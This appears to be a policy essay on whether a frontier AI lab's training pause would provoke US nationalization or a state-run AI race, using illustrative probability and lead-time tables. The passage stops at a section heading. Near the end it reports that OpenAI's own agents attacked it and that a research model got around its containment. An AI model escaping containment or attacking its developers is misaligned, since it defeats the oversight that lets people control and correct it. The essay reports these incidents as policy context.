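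Semafor's *Sam Altman pledges OpenAI deference to government amid Anthropic rift* (2026) reports Altman's view that an elected government should outrank unelected companies. He said he was terrified of AI companies that "act like they have more power than the government". Someone who held that view consistently would find it hard to defend a long private pause against a president who wanted training to continue. But Altman also said the government's treatment of Anthropic set "an extremely scary precedent", so his deference seems to have limits. He also had a practical reason to sound cooperative, because OpenAI was renegotiating its terms with the Pentagon that month.

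Amodei's remarks are quoted as support for a government takeover more often than they deserve. In June an interviewer asked him why the US government wouldn't take over Anthropic. He replied that governments had built or helped to build almost every earlier major technology, and that he would not have chosen to leave AI mostly to private companies, according to TweakTown's *Anthropic's CEO confirms he can be fired as CEO*. He returned to the subject on September 13 on CBS's *Sunday Morning*, in an interview that CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026) presents with his line "We need to slow down."

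*Anthropic CEO Says He's 'Uncomfortable' With AI Being Built by Private Companies* (Bolt, 2026) reports that Amodei told interviewer Jo Ling Kent it had always been "very strange" that a private company was building this technology, and that he was uncomfortable with it. Asked whether he would give it up to the government, he said, "To the right combination of governments." When Kent pressed him on whether he would hand over the company, he answered that a single government could abuse the technology as easily as a single company could, and that he had in mind a group of democratically elected governments. Even then he was unsure about "handing over" and preferred "some kind of joint governance".

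Amodei shares the unease behind the calls for state control but rejects the most obvious remedy, an American government-run project, because he worries about a single government controlling AGI. Neither he nor Altman proposed a state project because a company had paused. But their remarks make it harder for the companies to resist one, because an official who wanted to take over could quote both chief executives on how odd the present arrangement is.

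Bolt, writing for the conservative site Townhall, drew the opposite lesson and argued that people should be thankful no government bureau is building AI. Bolt is only one columnist, but many of the people a Republican administration listens to dislike state control for reasons that a safety warning won't change.

### Ending the race at home

A third argument for a state project is that a developer that wants to slow down can't, because its competitors, which face the same pressure, would take its customers and investors. A single public project would have no domestic rivals and could take its time. Aschenbrenner makes a version of this argument alongside the one about spies. He writes that competition could push every company to rush through the most dangerous period, and that the country might want to "spend some of our lead" on safety, which the companies could do only by coordinating.

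In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier and his regular coauthor Nathan Sanders write that OpenAI's founders, and then Anthropic's, feared what corporations like Google would do with AI, and that each group said its own company could be trusted. They argue that market incentives co-opted both companies, and they would like the models to serve democratic values instead of profits.

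A pause by a single company would test this argument. It would show that companies can't sustain restraint in a competitive market if the company lost its place while rivals carried on, and that they can if it stopped for two months and lost nothing.

A joint pause would be a harder test of these arguments. If several companies stopped together and all kept to it, they would have achieved the main benefit of a single public project without one, though they would probably have needed government approval. If one cheated, that would be a very strong argument for merging them by law.

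Schneier and Sanders would have the government act if investors turn away from OpenAI and Anthropic, which suggests a less obvious way a pause could lead to nationalization. Frontier developers need a great deal of outside money, and a company that stopped training for a year might not be able to raise it. If the company went broke, the state could end up owning it. This would be more like a rescue than an attempt to reach AGI first, and officials who wanted the fastest route to AGI might be unlikely to choose a rescued company. Ackerman found that many readers took his own call to nationalize as a call for a bailout, partly because France had paid industry heavily in its nationalizations of the 1980s.

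Thierer objects that competition is how people find out which ideas work. In a state-owned industry, officials would have to decide which companies to support and which technical approaches to develop, and he expects markets to stagnate as a result. People who think AI is moving too fast may welcome that, but the objection also applies to safety, since a single project that chose a bad method of controlling its models would have no competitor with a better one.

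A public project would end only the domestic race. Aschenbrenner wants his version to beat the authoritarian powers, and pooling the country's chips and researchers could make it faster than any company is now. The research group Forethought and the philosopher Nick Bostrom have written about whether centralizing development would make it safer overall. It could just as easily leave the government rushing development the way companies do now.

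### Sharing the wealth

The proposal that got furthest in Congress in 2026 is mainly about money. Senator Bernie Sanders argued for it in a floor speech on June 1, printed in the Congressional Record's *American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026). He said that companies built AI from the books, songs, code and conversations of millions of people, without asking or paying them. He argued that the public should share in the wealth a public resource produces, as Alaskans do with their state's oil, and that a handful of billionaires should not decide the future of humanity. He concluded that the public should own half of the largest AI companies.

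The bill, the U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026), followed on June 18. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Proposes the ‘American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act’* (2026), it would impose a one-time 50 percent tax, payable in stock, on companies that work on AI and have gross receipts of at least $200 million a year. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* estimates that the stock would be worth $7 trillion, enough to pay everyone in the country more than $1,000 a year from a 5 percent annual dividend. Companies with other lines of business would have to split off their AI work so that the public's stake would be in the AI work itself.

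Under Sanders's proposal, the public would own shares in the companies, which would go on doing the work. A seven-member commission would vote the shares. The president would choose its members from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress, with Senate approval. In his speech, Sanders also promised the government as many board seats as the other owners. Half the votes are enough to block a decision but not to force one through, so commissioners could try to stop a reckless release but couldn't order a company to build AGI.

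Trump has shown interest in more limited government ownership. On June 5 he said that the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). Under one plan, OpenAI would donate shares to a public wealth fund and Anthropic would not take part. Techdirt mentions a reported offer by OpenAI of a 5 percent stake, a tenth of what Sanders wants.

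Sacks called the Sanders plan a "stupidity tax" and warned against nationalization (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'*). He blamed Altman and Amodei for the climate that produced the plan, saying they had begun to take back their claims of massive job losses but had already damaged public trust. Jacobin's *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* (2026) uses the same warnings to support the plan. It argues that if executives are right that their products will ruin so many livelihoods, they can hardly call it unfair for the public to take a share of their companies. A Trump adviser and a socialist magazine agree that the industry's warnings helped the case for public ownership. A pause would be a more forceful warning than any interview, although a pause over a security incident would be little evidence of coming job losses.

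The left is divided over the remedy. Jacobin's *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026) contends that AI's purpose is to cheapen labor and that changing its owner would not alter this. Schneier and Nathan Sanders share Senator Bernie Sanders's fear of concentrated power but reject the stock fund in *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan*. Thierer, from the free-market side, would use broad-based taxes or general regulations instead.

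A pause would leave most of the wealth argument unchanged, because the claim that AI belongs to the people whose work trained it does not depend on whether development continues. The dividend might shrink, though, since half of a company that has fallen behind is worth less. That would make a stake in a cautious developer less attractive to a politician who had promised voters a check.

Sanders himself would probably not object to a pause. He wants the public to have the "ability to slow it down", and in August, a week before OpenAI announced its first halt, he called for a pause in all AI development. But under this bill, the public's directors could also vote down a company's proposal for a long halt if they thought that losing ground to China would hurt Americans more than the model would.

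## The view that a pause would bring on a state-directed race

Sanders wants the public to be able to slow AI down. People who fear a private pause expect Washington to speed it up instead. They think that if a careful company stopped, the government would respond with a crash program that excluded that company. Hardly anyone seems to have made the full argument in print, though all its parts appear in work by people making other points.

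Most published arguments against a company pausing alone concern rival companies or foreign countries and do not go on to predict a state-run project. The best-known recent one is "Against SURA" ("stop unilaterally, raise awareness") by the blogger Scott Alexander. Mowshowitz (2026) lists Alexander's core claims in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. The main one is that a company that stops alone damages the fallback plan, in which the companies that care most about safety stay ahead. None of the listed claims is that a pause would provoke a state project. According to Fudan University, Anthropic's June 2026 report said that a pause by one laboratory would accomplish much less than a coordinated one. The Internet Governance Project, a research group, argues in *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) that a moratorium would need every government and every firm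 in the computer industry to comply.

A commenter on *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, comes closer to this view, warning that a unilateral halt "differentially advantages the least responsible actors". That covers most of the worry about a state-directed race if a government in a hurry counts as one of those actors, but the commenter doesn't mention a government project. Palantir's chief executive predicted nationalization, but for companies that refuse to work with the military.

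### The competition route

Suppose the company with the best American model stops training in early 2027 and won't say when it will resume, while Chinese developers carry on. Officials regard the company's models as a national asset, so they see the halt as giving away the country's lead. They decide that helping the remaining American companies with contracts and chips would take too long, or that those companies might stop next, so they fund a crash program or run one themselves. They keep the halted company out of it because it might stop again partway through.

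The idea that officials would see a pause as a national loss has decent support. When industry leaders asked for a slowdown in September, Trump answered "Whoever wins AI, wins", as Garekar (2026) reported in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. According to Truthdig's *Why Trump Opted for Existential AI Risks* (2026), an administration that treats American technological primacy as a security imperative can oppose any slowdown as strategically dangerous. Even Amodei, the chief executive of a cautious developer, makes some of this argument in an essay that calls for a slower pace. He writes that not building AI deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers".

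The loss might be smaller than officials think. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too. Chinese developers would have worse algorithms to steal and weaker American models to distill, which means training their own models on another model's answers. But the paper is about rules for the whole American industry. If one company stopped alone, Chinese developers could copy whichever American company took the lead, so the pause would slow them less.

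On September 13, Sacks wrote that if a company's unreleased models were scary enough to make it want to slow down, "I support your decision to be responsible." He didn't treat one company's slowdown as a national loss, but he objected to companies that asked for rules to bind everyone else as well. Sacks had left the White House by then, but the post is some evidence that an official focused on competition with China could be untroubled by a single company's pause.

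The argument is weaker at the step where officials decide that helping the remaining companies isn't enough. Those companies would want the halted company's customers anyway, and paying them to go faster is quicker than starting a federal program. Aid would look inadequate if the halted company had been far ahead of the others, or if only that company could do something the military badly needed.

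The closest real test of whether Washington would leave a company out came in February 2026, when Anthropic resisted the Pentagon's terms for military use of its models. According to Bloomberg's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026), officials gave the company until that Friday to comply. They threatened both to declare it a supply-chain risk and to invoke the Defense Production Act to use its software without its agreement. These threats conflict, since the first would exclude the company from defense work and the second would force it to take part.

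jhallard recounts that the dispute ended with the supply-chain label for Anthropic, yet the National Security Agency was later reportedly using Mythos. It seems officials will punish a company for its scruples but find it hard to do without the best model. A company that paused for a year would no longer have the best model, so it would be easier to exclude than Anthropic was.

### The alarm route

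A pause could also lead to state control by frightening officials. If they believed the company's warning, they might conclude that its model was a weapon that no private company should own. They would then accept Ackerman's premise about weapons of mass destruction without sharing any of the column's politics.

Officials have changed their minds about the danger of AI before. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the AI future was "not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". Members of the administration later began to reconsider because of a new frontier model, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. Since they were responding to the model itself, a company's evidence of danger would probably alarm officials more than its decision to pause.

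The effect of a pause would depend heavily on the company's reason for it. If the company stopped because its model was extraordinarily good at breaking into computers, officials would learn that such a model works as a weapon. They would have much less reason to want one if the company stopped because the model kept ignoring instructions, since that would show that nobody can control it.

In June, Sacks blamed the industry's warnings for the appeal of the Sanders plan and said he could see why the plan resonated with many on the right, according to Gizmodo's *The Leopard Is Eating David Sacks's Face*. The companies he had in mind were issuing warnings while they kept building. If a company stopped, the public could no longer accuse it of profiting from a disaster it had predicted, but its warning would also be easier to believe. A pause would therefore probably reduce the resentment Sacks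 described and increase the fear. Resentment leads to demands for a share of the money, as in the Sanders bill, whereas fear is more likely to lead to demands for control.

Even if the alarm route led to state control, it wouldn't necessarily lead to a race. Officials who took over a dangerous technology could lock it up. To race, they would also have to believe that China was about to get the same weapon, which brings back the competition argument. The alarm route also fits badly with the idea that the halted company would be left out, since officials who wanted the weapon would start with the company that had the alarming model. They might replace the executives, but they would want the model and the people who understood it.

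### Multiplying the steps

The competition route requires every step to happen, so its probability is the product of the steps' probabilities. The percentages below are invented to show the arithmetic. They assume that one leading company pauses for several months, and each is the chance that a step happens if all the steps above it have happened.

| Step | Invented chance | Whole chain if this step were certain |
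|---|---|---|
| Officials see the halt as a serious national loss | 50% | 3.6% |
| They judge aid to the remaining companies too little | 30% | 6% |
| They start or fund a crash program | 20% | 9% |
| The program leaves out the halted company | 60% | 3% |

The chance that all four steps happen is 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.018, or 1.8 percent. That may seem surprisingly low when no single step is absurd, but readers tend to judge a story like this by its most plausible step and forget that it depends on the others too.

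Doubling any of the four chances doubles the result, but the chance that officials start a crash program has the most room to rise. If that step were certain, the result would be 9 percent. It also has the least support from past events, since Congress has not funded the program the commission asked for in 2024. Someone who thinks 1.8 percent is far too low would need to explain why a pause would persuade Congress or the president to start a program when the commission's request did not.

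The chances could also rise together if a Chinese model suddenly passed the best American one during the pause. The first three might then reach 90, 60 and 50 percent, which would bring the probability of the whole chain to about 16 percent. In that case, though, the Chinese model would be a large part of the cause, and it might have set off a program even without a pause.

The government might start a crash program even without a pause, so the effect of a pause is the amount it adds to that chance. Suppose the chance without a pause is 10 percent over the same period. The first three steps give a pause a 3 percent chance of causing a program. Allowing for overlap, the chance of a program with a pause is 12.7 percent, an increase of 2.7 percentage points.

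Estimates of the baseline vary widely. Altman called a government AGI project unlikely on the current trajectory, according to AI Productivity, while Aschenbrenner expected one by 2027 or 2028. People who agree with Aschenbrenner have less reason to blame a pause for one. If the baseline were 80 percent, the same three steps would raise it only to 80.6 percent, though the project might come sooner.

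Suppose the chance of a state program is 10 percent without a pause and 12.7 percent with one. Suppose also that a program would exclude the cautious developer 20 percent of the time without a pause, because the company would still be a leading supplier, and 60 percent of the time with one. The pause then raises the chance of a program that excludes the company from 2 percent to about 7.6 percent. About 4 points of that increase come from programs that would have happened anyway but now exclude the company. On these numbers, a cautious developer should worry less about provoking a state program than about losing its place in one that would have happened anyway.

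### Why a long joint pause is different

A two-week halt by one company would end before Congress could do much more than schedule a hearing. Starting a large federal program takes far longer, so a pause would have to last many months to prompt such a program.

A pause also costs the company more the longer it lasts. Willison (2026) quotes Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, as saying that developers recoup much of a model's training cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up, and that every week of delay shortens that period. Ball was discussing government limits on releases, but the same reasoning applies to a company that delays its own model. A year's pause could use up the whole period, leaving the company with less money and much less influence over what officials did next.

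A long joint pause would also leave officials with few strong companies to help instead of starting a government program. Suppose the chance of a perceived national loss rises to 90 percent, the chance that aid is inadequate to 80 percent, and the chance of a crash program if both happen to 30 percent. With these invented numbers, the chance of a program through this route would be nearly 22 percent, compared with 3 percent for one company's pause.

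The program should be less likely to leave out the paused companies, though, because a joint pause would include most of the people who can do the work. jhallard argues that frontier work depends on a small number of scarce researchers. If the chance of exclusion were 40 percent, the probability of the whole chain would be 8.6 percent, almost five times the figure for one company.

A joint pause would probably need Washington's approval, so the worry is that the government could agree to one and then change its mind. An election or an impressive Chinese AI release could prompt the reversal. By then, officials would have had months to notice how few suppliers were still working.

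Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends a kind of pause that would be harder to use as a reason for a state program. A company stops its frontier training and moves staff to safety and product work, then resumes if other companies don't follow. In that case the pause is short, and officials have little reason to replace the company. But if the pause succeeds and other companies join, it lasts longer, and a long joint pause is the kind most likely to alarm Washington.

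### Officials who see the danger might slow down

If officials believed a company's warning, they might decide to slow the whole industry. The administration restricted Fable 5 in June because it was worried about the model, although it was reacting to a finished product rather than a pause.

Many people in the industry want the government to slow AI down. Lifland and colleagues describe an open letter in which over 1,000 employees of frontier developers asked the government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing AI development. A long pause by one of their employers would give them a strong new argument. In the example with a 10 percent baseline, the pause would only have to reduce the chance of a government-run program from other causes to about 7 percent to offset the extra risk it created.

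Alexander and Mowshowitz disagree about a closely related question. Alexander thinks that telling companies and their staff to stop unilaterally hurts even the chances of a global pause, while Mowshowitz thinks that people who quit and raise the alarm obviously help. Both are partly discussing individual resignations, which disrupt a company much less than a halt in training. Even if Mowshowitz is right, a government might react quite differently to a halt.

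But seeing the danger doesn't always make people slow down. In Alexander's fallback plan, the safety-minded companies widen their lead, pause together when AI is about to become truly dangerous, and release a safer model just before their rivals catch up. Vitalik Buterin (2026), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argues in *Contra Scott on SURA* that this is basically the same as openly jingoistic acceleration, because both assume that the good side must get there first. An official could adopt the plan by putting the United States in place of the companies, and would then race because they believed everything the paused company said about the danger.

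So the objection holds only if officials think that other countries would slow down too, or that the technology is dangerous no matter who builds it.

### An excuse for never pausing

A prediction like this could excuse a company from ever pausing, because Washington will always be able to start a crash program. Nobody will find out whether it is right until someone tries a long pause. It is also a convenient belief for executives and employees who hold shares, which doesn't make it false but is a good reason to ask for evidence beyond a plausible story.

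Alexander's case against stopping alone still allows some pauses. In a reply that Pace (2026) quotes in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, he says his first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause that the most safety-minded companies agree among themselves, though he accepts that they might fail to agree. People who argue that a pause would bring on a state race should be similarly specific, for example about how long a halt could safely last and how many companies could join it. If they answer that no halt is ever safe, they are using the argument as an excuse not to pause.

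A company could also plan for the risk by announcing, before it stopped, what would make it resume. Irving suggests resuming if other companies don't stop, and the company could add that it would resume if Congress funded a crash program or the Pentagon awarded the contracts for one. Irving points out that companies don't tend to act on ambiguous evidence about what others will do. An appropriation would be unambiguous, but by the time it passed, the company would have lost months of training and might no longer be able to change the government's mind.

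## The view that rival firms or new rules would fill the gap instead

Washington would have little reason to train its own frontier models while several private companies were still doing it. People who doubt that a pause would lead to a government-run project therefore tend to think that rivals might take over the work, or that the pause might strengthen the case for regulation. One company's decision might also barely affect what the government does.

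### Rivals as the substitute

If the company with the best American model stopped training for six months, officials who wanted a strong model could order one from the next company that week. That company already has researchers, chips and data centers, and its investors pay for most of the training. A federal program would first have to recruit similar people and wait for similar chips, and it would cost taxpayers much more. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three American frontier champions, so a pause by one would leave two. If the government sped those two up with contracts and priority orders, the result would be a state-funded race rather than a government-run project.

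People usually use the replaceability argument, that someone else would build the same model and might be less careful, to oppose a pause. But if rivals really do the same work, Washington loses very little and doesn't need to replace the paused company with a project of its own.

It is hard to argue both that one company's pause would be pointless because rivals would carry on and that it would be dangerous because the government would step in. The rivals would have to be good enough to make the pause futile but too weak to satisfy officials. That could happen if only the paused company could do something the military badly needed, or if officials overestimated the loss from the pause. Anyone who makes both claims should say which of these they have in mind.

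If rivals can do the same work as a company that pauses, officials can more easily leave that company out of a state program. Replaceability therefore fits much better with the worry that the company would lose its place in a program that was coming anyway than with the worry that its pause would hasten one.

### A worked example of the lead

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a developer gains one point for each month of training at full speed. The leading American company has 8 points, its American rival has 6 and the best Chinese developer has 0. The American lead, measured from the best American model, is 8 months.

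Suppose the leading American developer is 8 months ahead of the Chinese developer, its American rival is 6 months ahead, and all three advance at the same rate. If the leader alone pauses for three months, the rival overtakes it and remains 6 months ahead of the Chinese developer, so the American lead falls from 8 months to 6. The lead shrinks only during the first two months, until the rival catches up with the paused leader, so even a longer pause would reduce it by no more than the leader's 2-month edge over its rival.

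| Length of pause | American lead if only the leader pauses | American lead if every American company pauses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 months | 8 months |
| 1 month | 7 months | 7 months |
| 2 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 3 months | 6 months | 5 months |
| 8 months | 6 months | 0 |

The pausing company loses much more ground than the country does. After three months it has gone from 2 months ahead of its rival to 1 month behind, and it falls another month behind with each further month of pause, while the country loses no more ground. A pause by the second-placed company would not set the country back at all, because the leader would still be ahead.

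The example assumes that everyone who keeps training moves at the same speed, no one copies anyone else, and the paused company keeps its staff. If the American rival moved at only three-quarters of the Chinese pace, it would stand at 15 after a year and the Chinese developer at 12. The American lead would be down to 3 months and still shrinking, so the 2-month limit on the loss would no longer hold.

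Copying mostly affects the joint pause. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) divide Chinese capabilities into a homegrown part and a part derived from the United States through routes such as smuggled chips, espionage and distillation. They argue that the useful question is how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down. If a quarter of Chinese progress came from copying and ended as soon as American companies jointly paused, the 8-month lead would last almost 11 months. In practice, the copying wouldn't end at once, because Chinese developers could keep learning from models that were already public.

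The result could depend on where the paused company's researchers went. Those who joined its American rival would speed that rival up, and the national lead might even grow. If researchers left the field or went abroad, the country would lose more than the example suggests.

### How large the gaps are in late 2026

Estimates of the real gap between American and Chinese models differ by a factor of about three. The shortest comes from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which compares public models on a common index. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on November 4, and it grew because no better open-weight model came out in the meantime.

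Other estimates of China's lag are longer. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the US government, put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in April 2026. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that export controls and a crackdown on distillation could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind.

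Analysts disagree partly because they use different methods. Companies release models in jumps, so a Chinese model rarely has the same score as an American one. As *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* explains, an analyst can compare it with the nearest American model above or below it, or fit smooth curves to both countries' scores. Raschka uses the first American model that matched or beat the Chinese score, which tends to make the gap look short. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, which could hide progress on either side.

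The gap between Chinese and American models also depends on the skill. Moonshot said its earlier Kimi K3 was comparable to the best American models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*. But government testers found it significantly below the newest frontier models at hacking, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). A defense official might reasonably care more about the hacking result than about a general index.

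A month of lead also seems to represent more capability than it used to, because progress has sped up. Epoch AI found that the frontier had risen by 14 points a year on its index since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Since January 2026, according to Epoch AI, open-weight models have trailed closed ones by an average of 8 points, or about four months. Eight points in four months is a pace of 24 points a year.

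The assumption of equal speed may already be wrong. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that the length of tasks open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. Mozilla has long championed open software, and short trends like these change quickly. But if the difference lasted, the best open models, which are now Chinese, would gain on American companies even without a pause.

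There is less evidence about the gaps between American companies. Amodei, an executive with a good view of the competition, has said they are rarely more than a few months apart, and public releases are consistent with that. On Epoch AI's list of record-setting models, Google took the top place from OpenAI on March 31, 2025, and lost it again 16 days later. The gaps are larger below the top companies. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the frontier on December 3, by Raschka's measure, and about three months behind Kimi. An official looking for a substitute would therefore have few companies to choose from.

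On these estimates, one company's pause would shorten the American lead by a few months at most, as long as its closest rival kept up. The halts of 2026 probably shortened it by much less. Karpf (2026) wrote in September, in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, that Anthropic was winning the race. If that was true throughout the summer, OpenAI's two halts did not shorten the American lead at all. But if the lead is only three months, as Raschka's figure suggests, a three-month joint pause could use all of it, and a year's joint pause would be too long even if the lead is nine months.

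### Willing rivals

Substitution also requires rivals that want to continue. According to Karpf, Altman and Elon Musk both responded favorably to Amodei's first pacing essay. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, calls this a rare moment of agreement between competitors, though other forces were still pushing for acceleration. Companies that agree with the leader's decision to stop are less reliable substitutes, but they still have an incentive to continue, because a rival's pause is their best chance to take its customers.

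If two of the three leading companies stopped, the government would depend on a single firm that could set its own price and might stop next. Officials might then want a say in how that firm was run, which would be a step toward state control even though the firm was still training models.

The prediction that substitutes would fill the gap would become believable if a leading company stopped for several months, its government work moved to competitors, and nobody in Congress proposed funding a federal training program. The American lead over China would also have to stop shrinking once the paused company's closest rival had caught up with it. If the lead kept shrinking while the remaining American companies trained at full speed, officials would have reason to think that those companies weren't enough. The short halts of 2026 can't settle this, because hardly anyone needed a substitute for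 two weeks.

### A halt as an argument for rules

When a company stops because it doubts its own safety work, the obvious response is to check every company's safety work, since a government race to build AGI would speed up the work the company had just called dangerous. Zoë Baird, a former adviser to the US commerce secretary, argues along these lines in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (2026). Baird writes that industries don't usually lobby for their own regulation, and that when they do, "the debate about whether government needs to act should be over." Baird would immediately require embedded independent reviewers and government safety reviews. A commission would then work out the federal role, the duties of developers and the case for agreements with China, and would issue its first report in six months.

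Baird makes this proposal while also wanting to maintain America's lead. The essay responds to executives' warnings and public alarm and doesn't mention OpenAI's halts, so it is evidence that warnings lead some people to want rules, but only indirect evidence about pauses.

A paused company has its own reason to want rules, since they would slow the rivals overtaking it. In June 2026, Amodei called for binding regulation modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration's, with technical testing for frontier models like that required for airplanes. Private companies such as Boeing still build the airplanes under that system. In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators and asked governments to require the same of other frontier companies, citing the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks.

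By November the proposals included limits on the speed of AI development. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses Amodei's five principles for legislation, which cover risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI building its own successors), and pacing the frontier. A company that paused while promoting these principles would give officials a ready-made alternative to starting a government-run project.

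People who distrust the companies can reach a similar conclusion. Karpf thinks Amodei should have less power over the technology, and says a race between "a handful of unencumbered tech companies" is likely to produce the worst outcomes. Karpf's answer is regulation, which shapes what markets reward. For someone who holds that view, a voluntary pause raises the question of why the public has to rely on an executive's conscience.

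*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes a common limit based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Each company would promise not to cross the limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a set milestone. OpenAI published its internal figures even though they help competitors see where it stands. In reply, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, but warned that the measure leaves out reinforcement learning, which teaches models much of their skill at coding and science. A company could therefore stay under the limit and still build a far more capable model.

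If companies did agree on a good measure, a pause would alarm officials much less, because they would see the company as waiting at a limit its rivals would soon reach too, rather than dropping out of the race.

Some people want a pause mainly because it could lead to a treaty. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible to buy time and show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. Lifland thinks slowing down at home wouldn't be enough, because getting the risk very low would take many years, far longer than the American lead.

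One company's pause would be a weak signal of this kind. In the worked example, the American lead never falls below 6 months when only the leader stops, so Beijing would see American AI advancing almost as before. Lifland's plan also has a fallback in which, if China seemed determined to race regardless, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China down. Officials who tried for a treaty and failed could then end up reluctantly directing a race.

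The biggest weakness of the rules prediction is that support for rules doesn't guarantee they will pass. The September 2026 accord is voluntary, and Sacks objected to rules for everyone. The process is also slow, and most private pauses would be over before it finished. Baird points out that after the September 11 attacks, a private task force took six months to produce a blueprint, and the official commission took another 20 months to incorporate it into its findings.

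The prediction that new rules would fill the gap would be believable only if lawmakers cited a halt as their reason for a licensing, audit or treaty proposal, and at least one binding measure passed. Op-eds asking for rules aren't enough. It would also matter how officials used their new powers. A license that lets the state stop a training run is still a rule, but if officials used it to choose which models a company trained, and how fast, the government would effectively control the company even if it stayed privately owned.

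### A pause that changes nothing

It is also possible that state involvement depends on what AI can do, security incidents and election results, and that one company's pause has little effect on any of these. This is a natural view if governments mostly react to large events, and the events of June 2026 fit it. Anthropic had reportedly placed half a dozen engineers at the National Security Agency to help with offensive cyber operations, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. The same month, a Commerce Department order cut off all foreign nationals from the company's two newest models, including Fable 5. The government was working closely with Anthropic while restricting it, in both cases because of what its models could do and not in response to a pause.

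Foreign progress had a similar effect. In July, four weeks before OpenAI announced its first halt, Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, described American AI policy as being at a crossroads because of China's advances. Elections could matter more than either. A new Congress takes office in January 2027, and its views on public ownership or regulation might change federal AI policy far more than a six-week delay at one company.

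The strongest objection to this view is that a pause changes some of the conditions it depends on. If officials respond to capability, they will notice when the country's best developer stops producing better models, and the reason for the halt may alarm them. But a pause might well reduce their interest in that company, because they can't restrict or commandeer a model it never trained.

A two-week halt with no visible effect on policy would be weak evidence for this prediction, because someone who feared a state race would also expect so short a halt to have no effect. Convincing evidence would be a long pause by a leading company, preferably one not caused by a security incident, after which the government made the same decisions people had expected before the pause. A single senior official who proposed a government-run project and gave the pause as the reason would refute the strong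 version.

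## How politicians and governments responded to the halts of 2026

OpenAI halted some of its training twice in 2026 and Anthropic postponed the training of its next model, but nobody tried a long pause. President Trump mocked the industry's calls for a slowdown, and two weeks later signed a voluntary safety accord with the companies that had made them. The people who made the best-known calls for state ownership of AI that year gave reasons other than the halts, and in December private companies were still training the leading models.

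### What stopped, and when the public heard

| What the company stopped | When it stopped | When it told the public | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks in the summer | August 18 | An attack by its own agents, and the hacking ability of a new model |
| OpenAI: its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Still on hold on August 18 | August 18 | It wanted more evidence of alignment first |
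| OpenAI: training of its most capable models | September 20 to October 1 | September 25 | A research model got around its containment |
| Anthropic: pretraining of its next generation of models | November until January at the earliest | November 30 | It wanted better security and alignment |

Reports disagree about when OpenAI's second halt began. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts it on September 25, while OpenAI says the halt ran from September 20 to October 1. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) is consistent with OpenAI's dates, since it reported on September 26 that the escape had happened the previous weekend. The public therefore probably learned of the halt on September 25 and knew about it for only the last six of its 11 days.

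Anthropic's delay was still under way in early December. Amodei announced it, and ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) carried the Associated Press report. At least a month of the delay remained when he spoke, and Anthropic will extend it if its safety work isn't good enough by January.

According to *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves the software that detects misuse. It had already moved dozens of technical staff from its main capability teams to safety and security, and it is now moving more than 100 others, including several of its most senior capability leads. These moves could slow the company well after January, because the teams that build the next model will have lost some of their best people.

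### August: a senator asks for a pause

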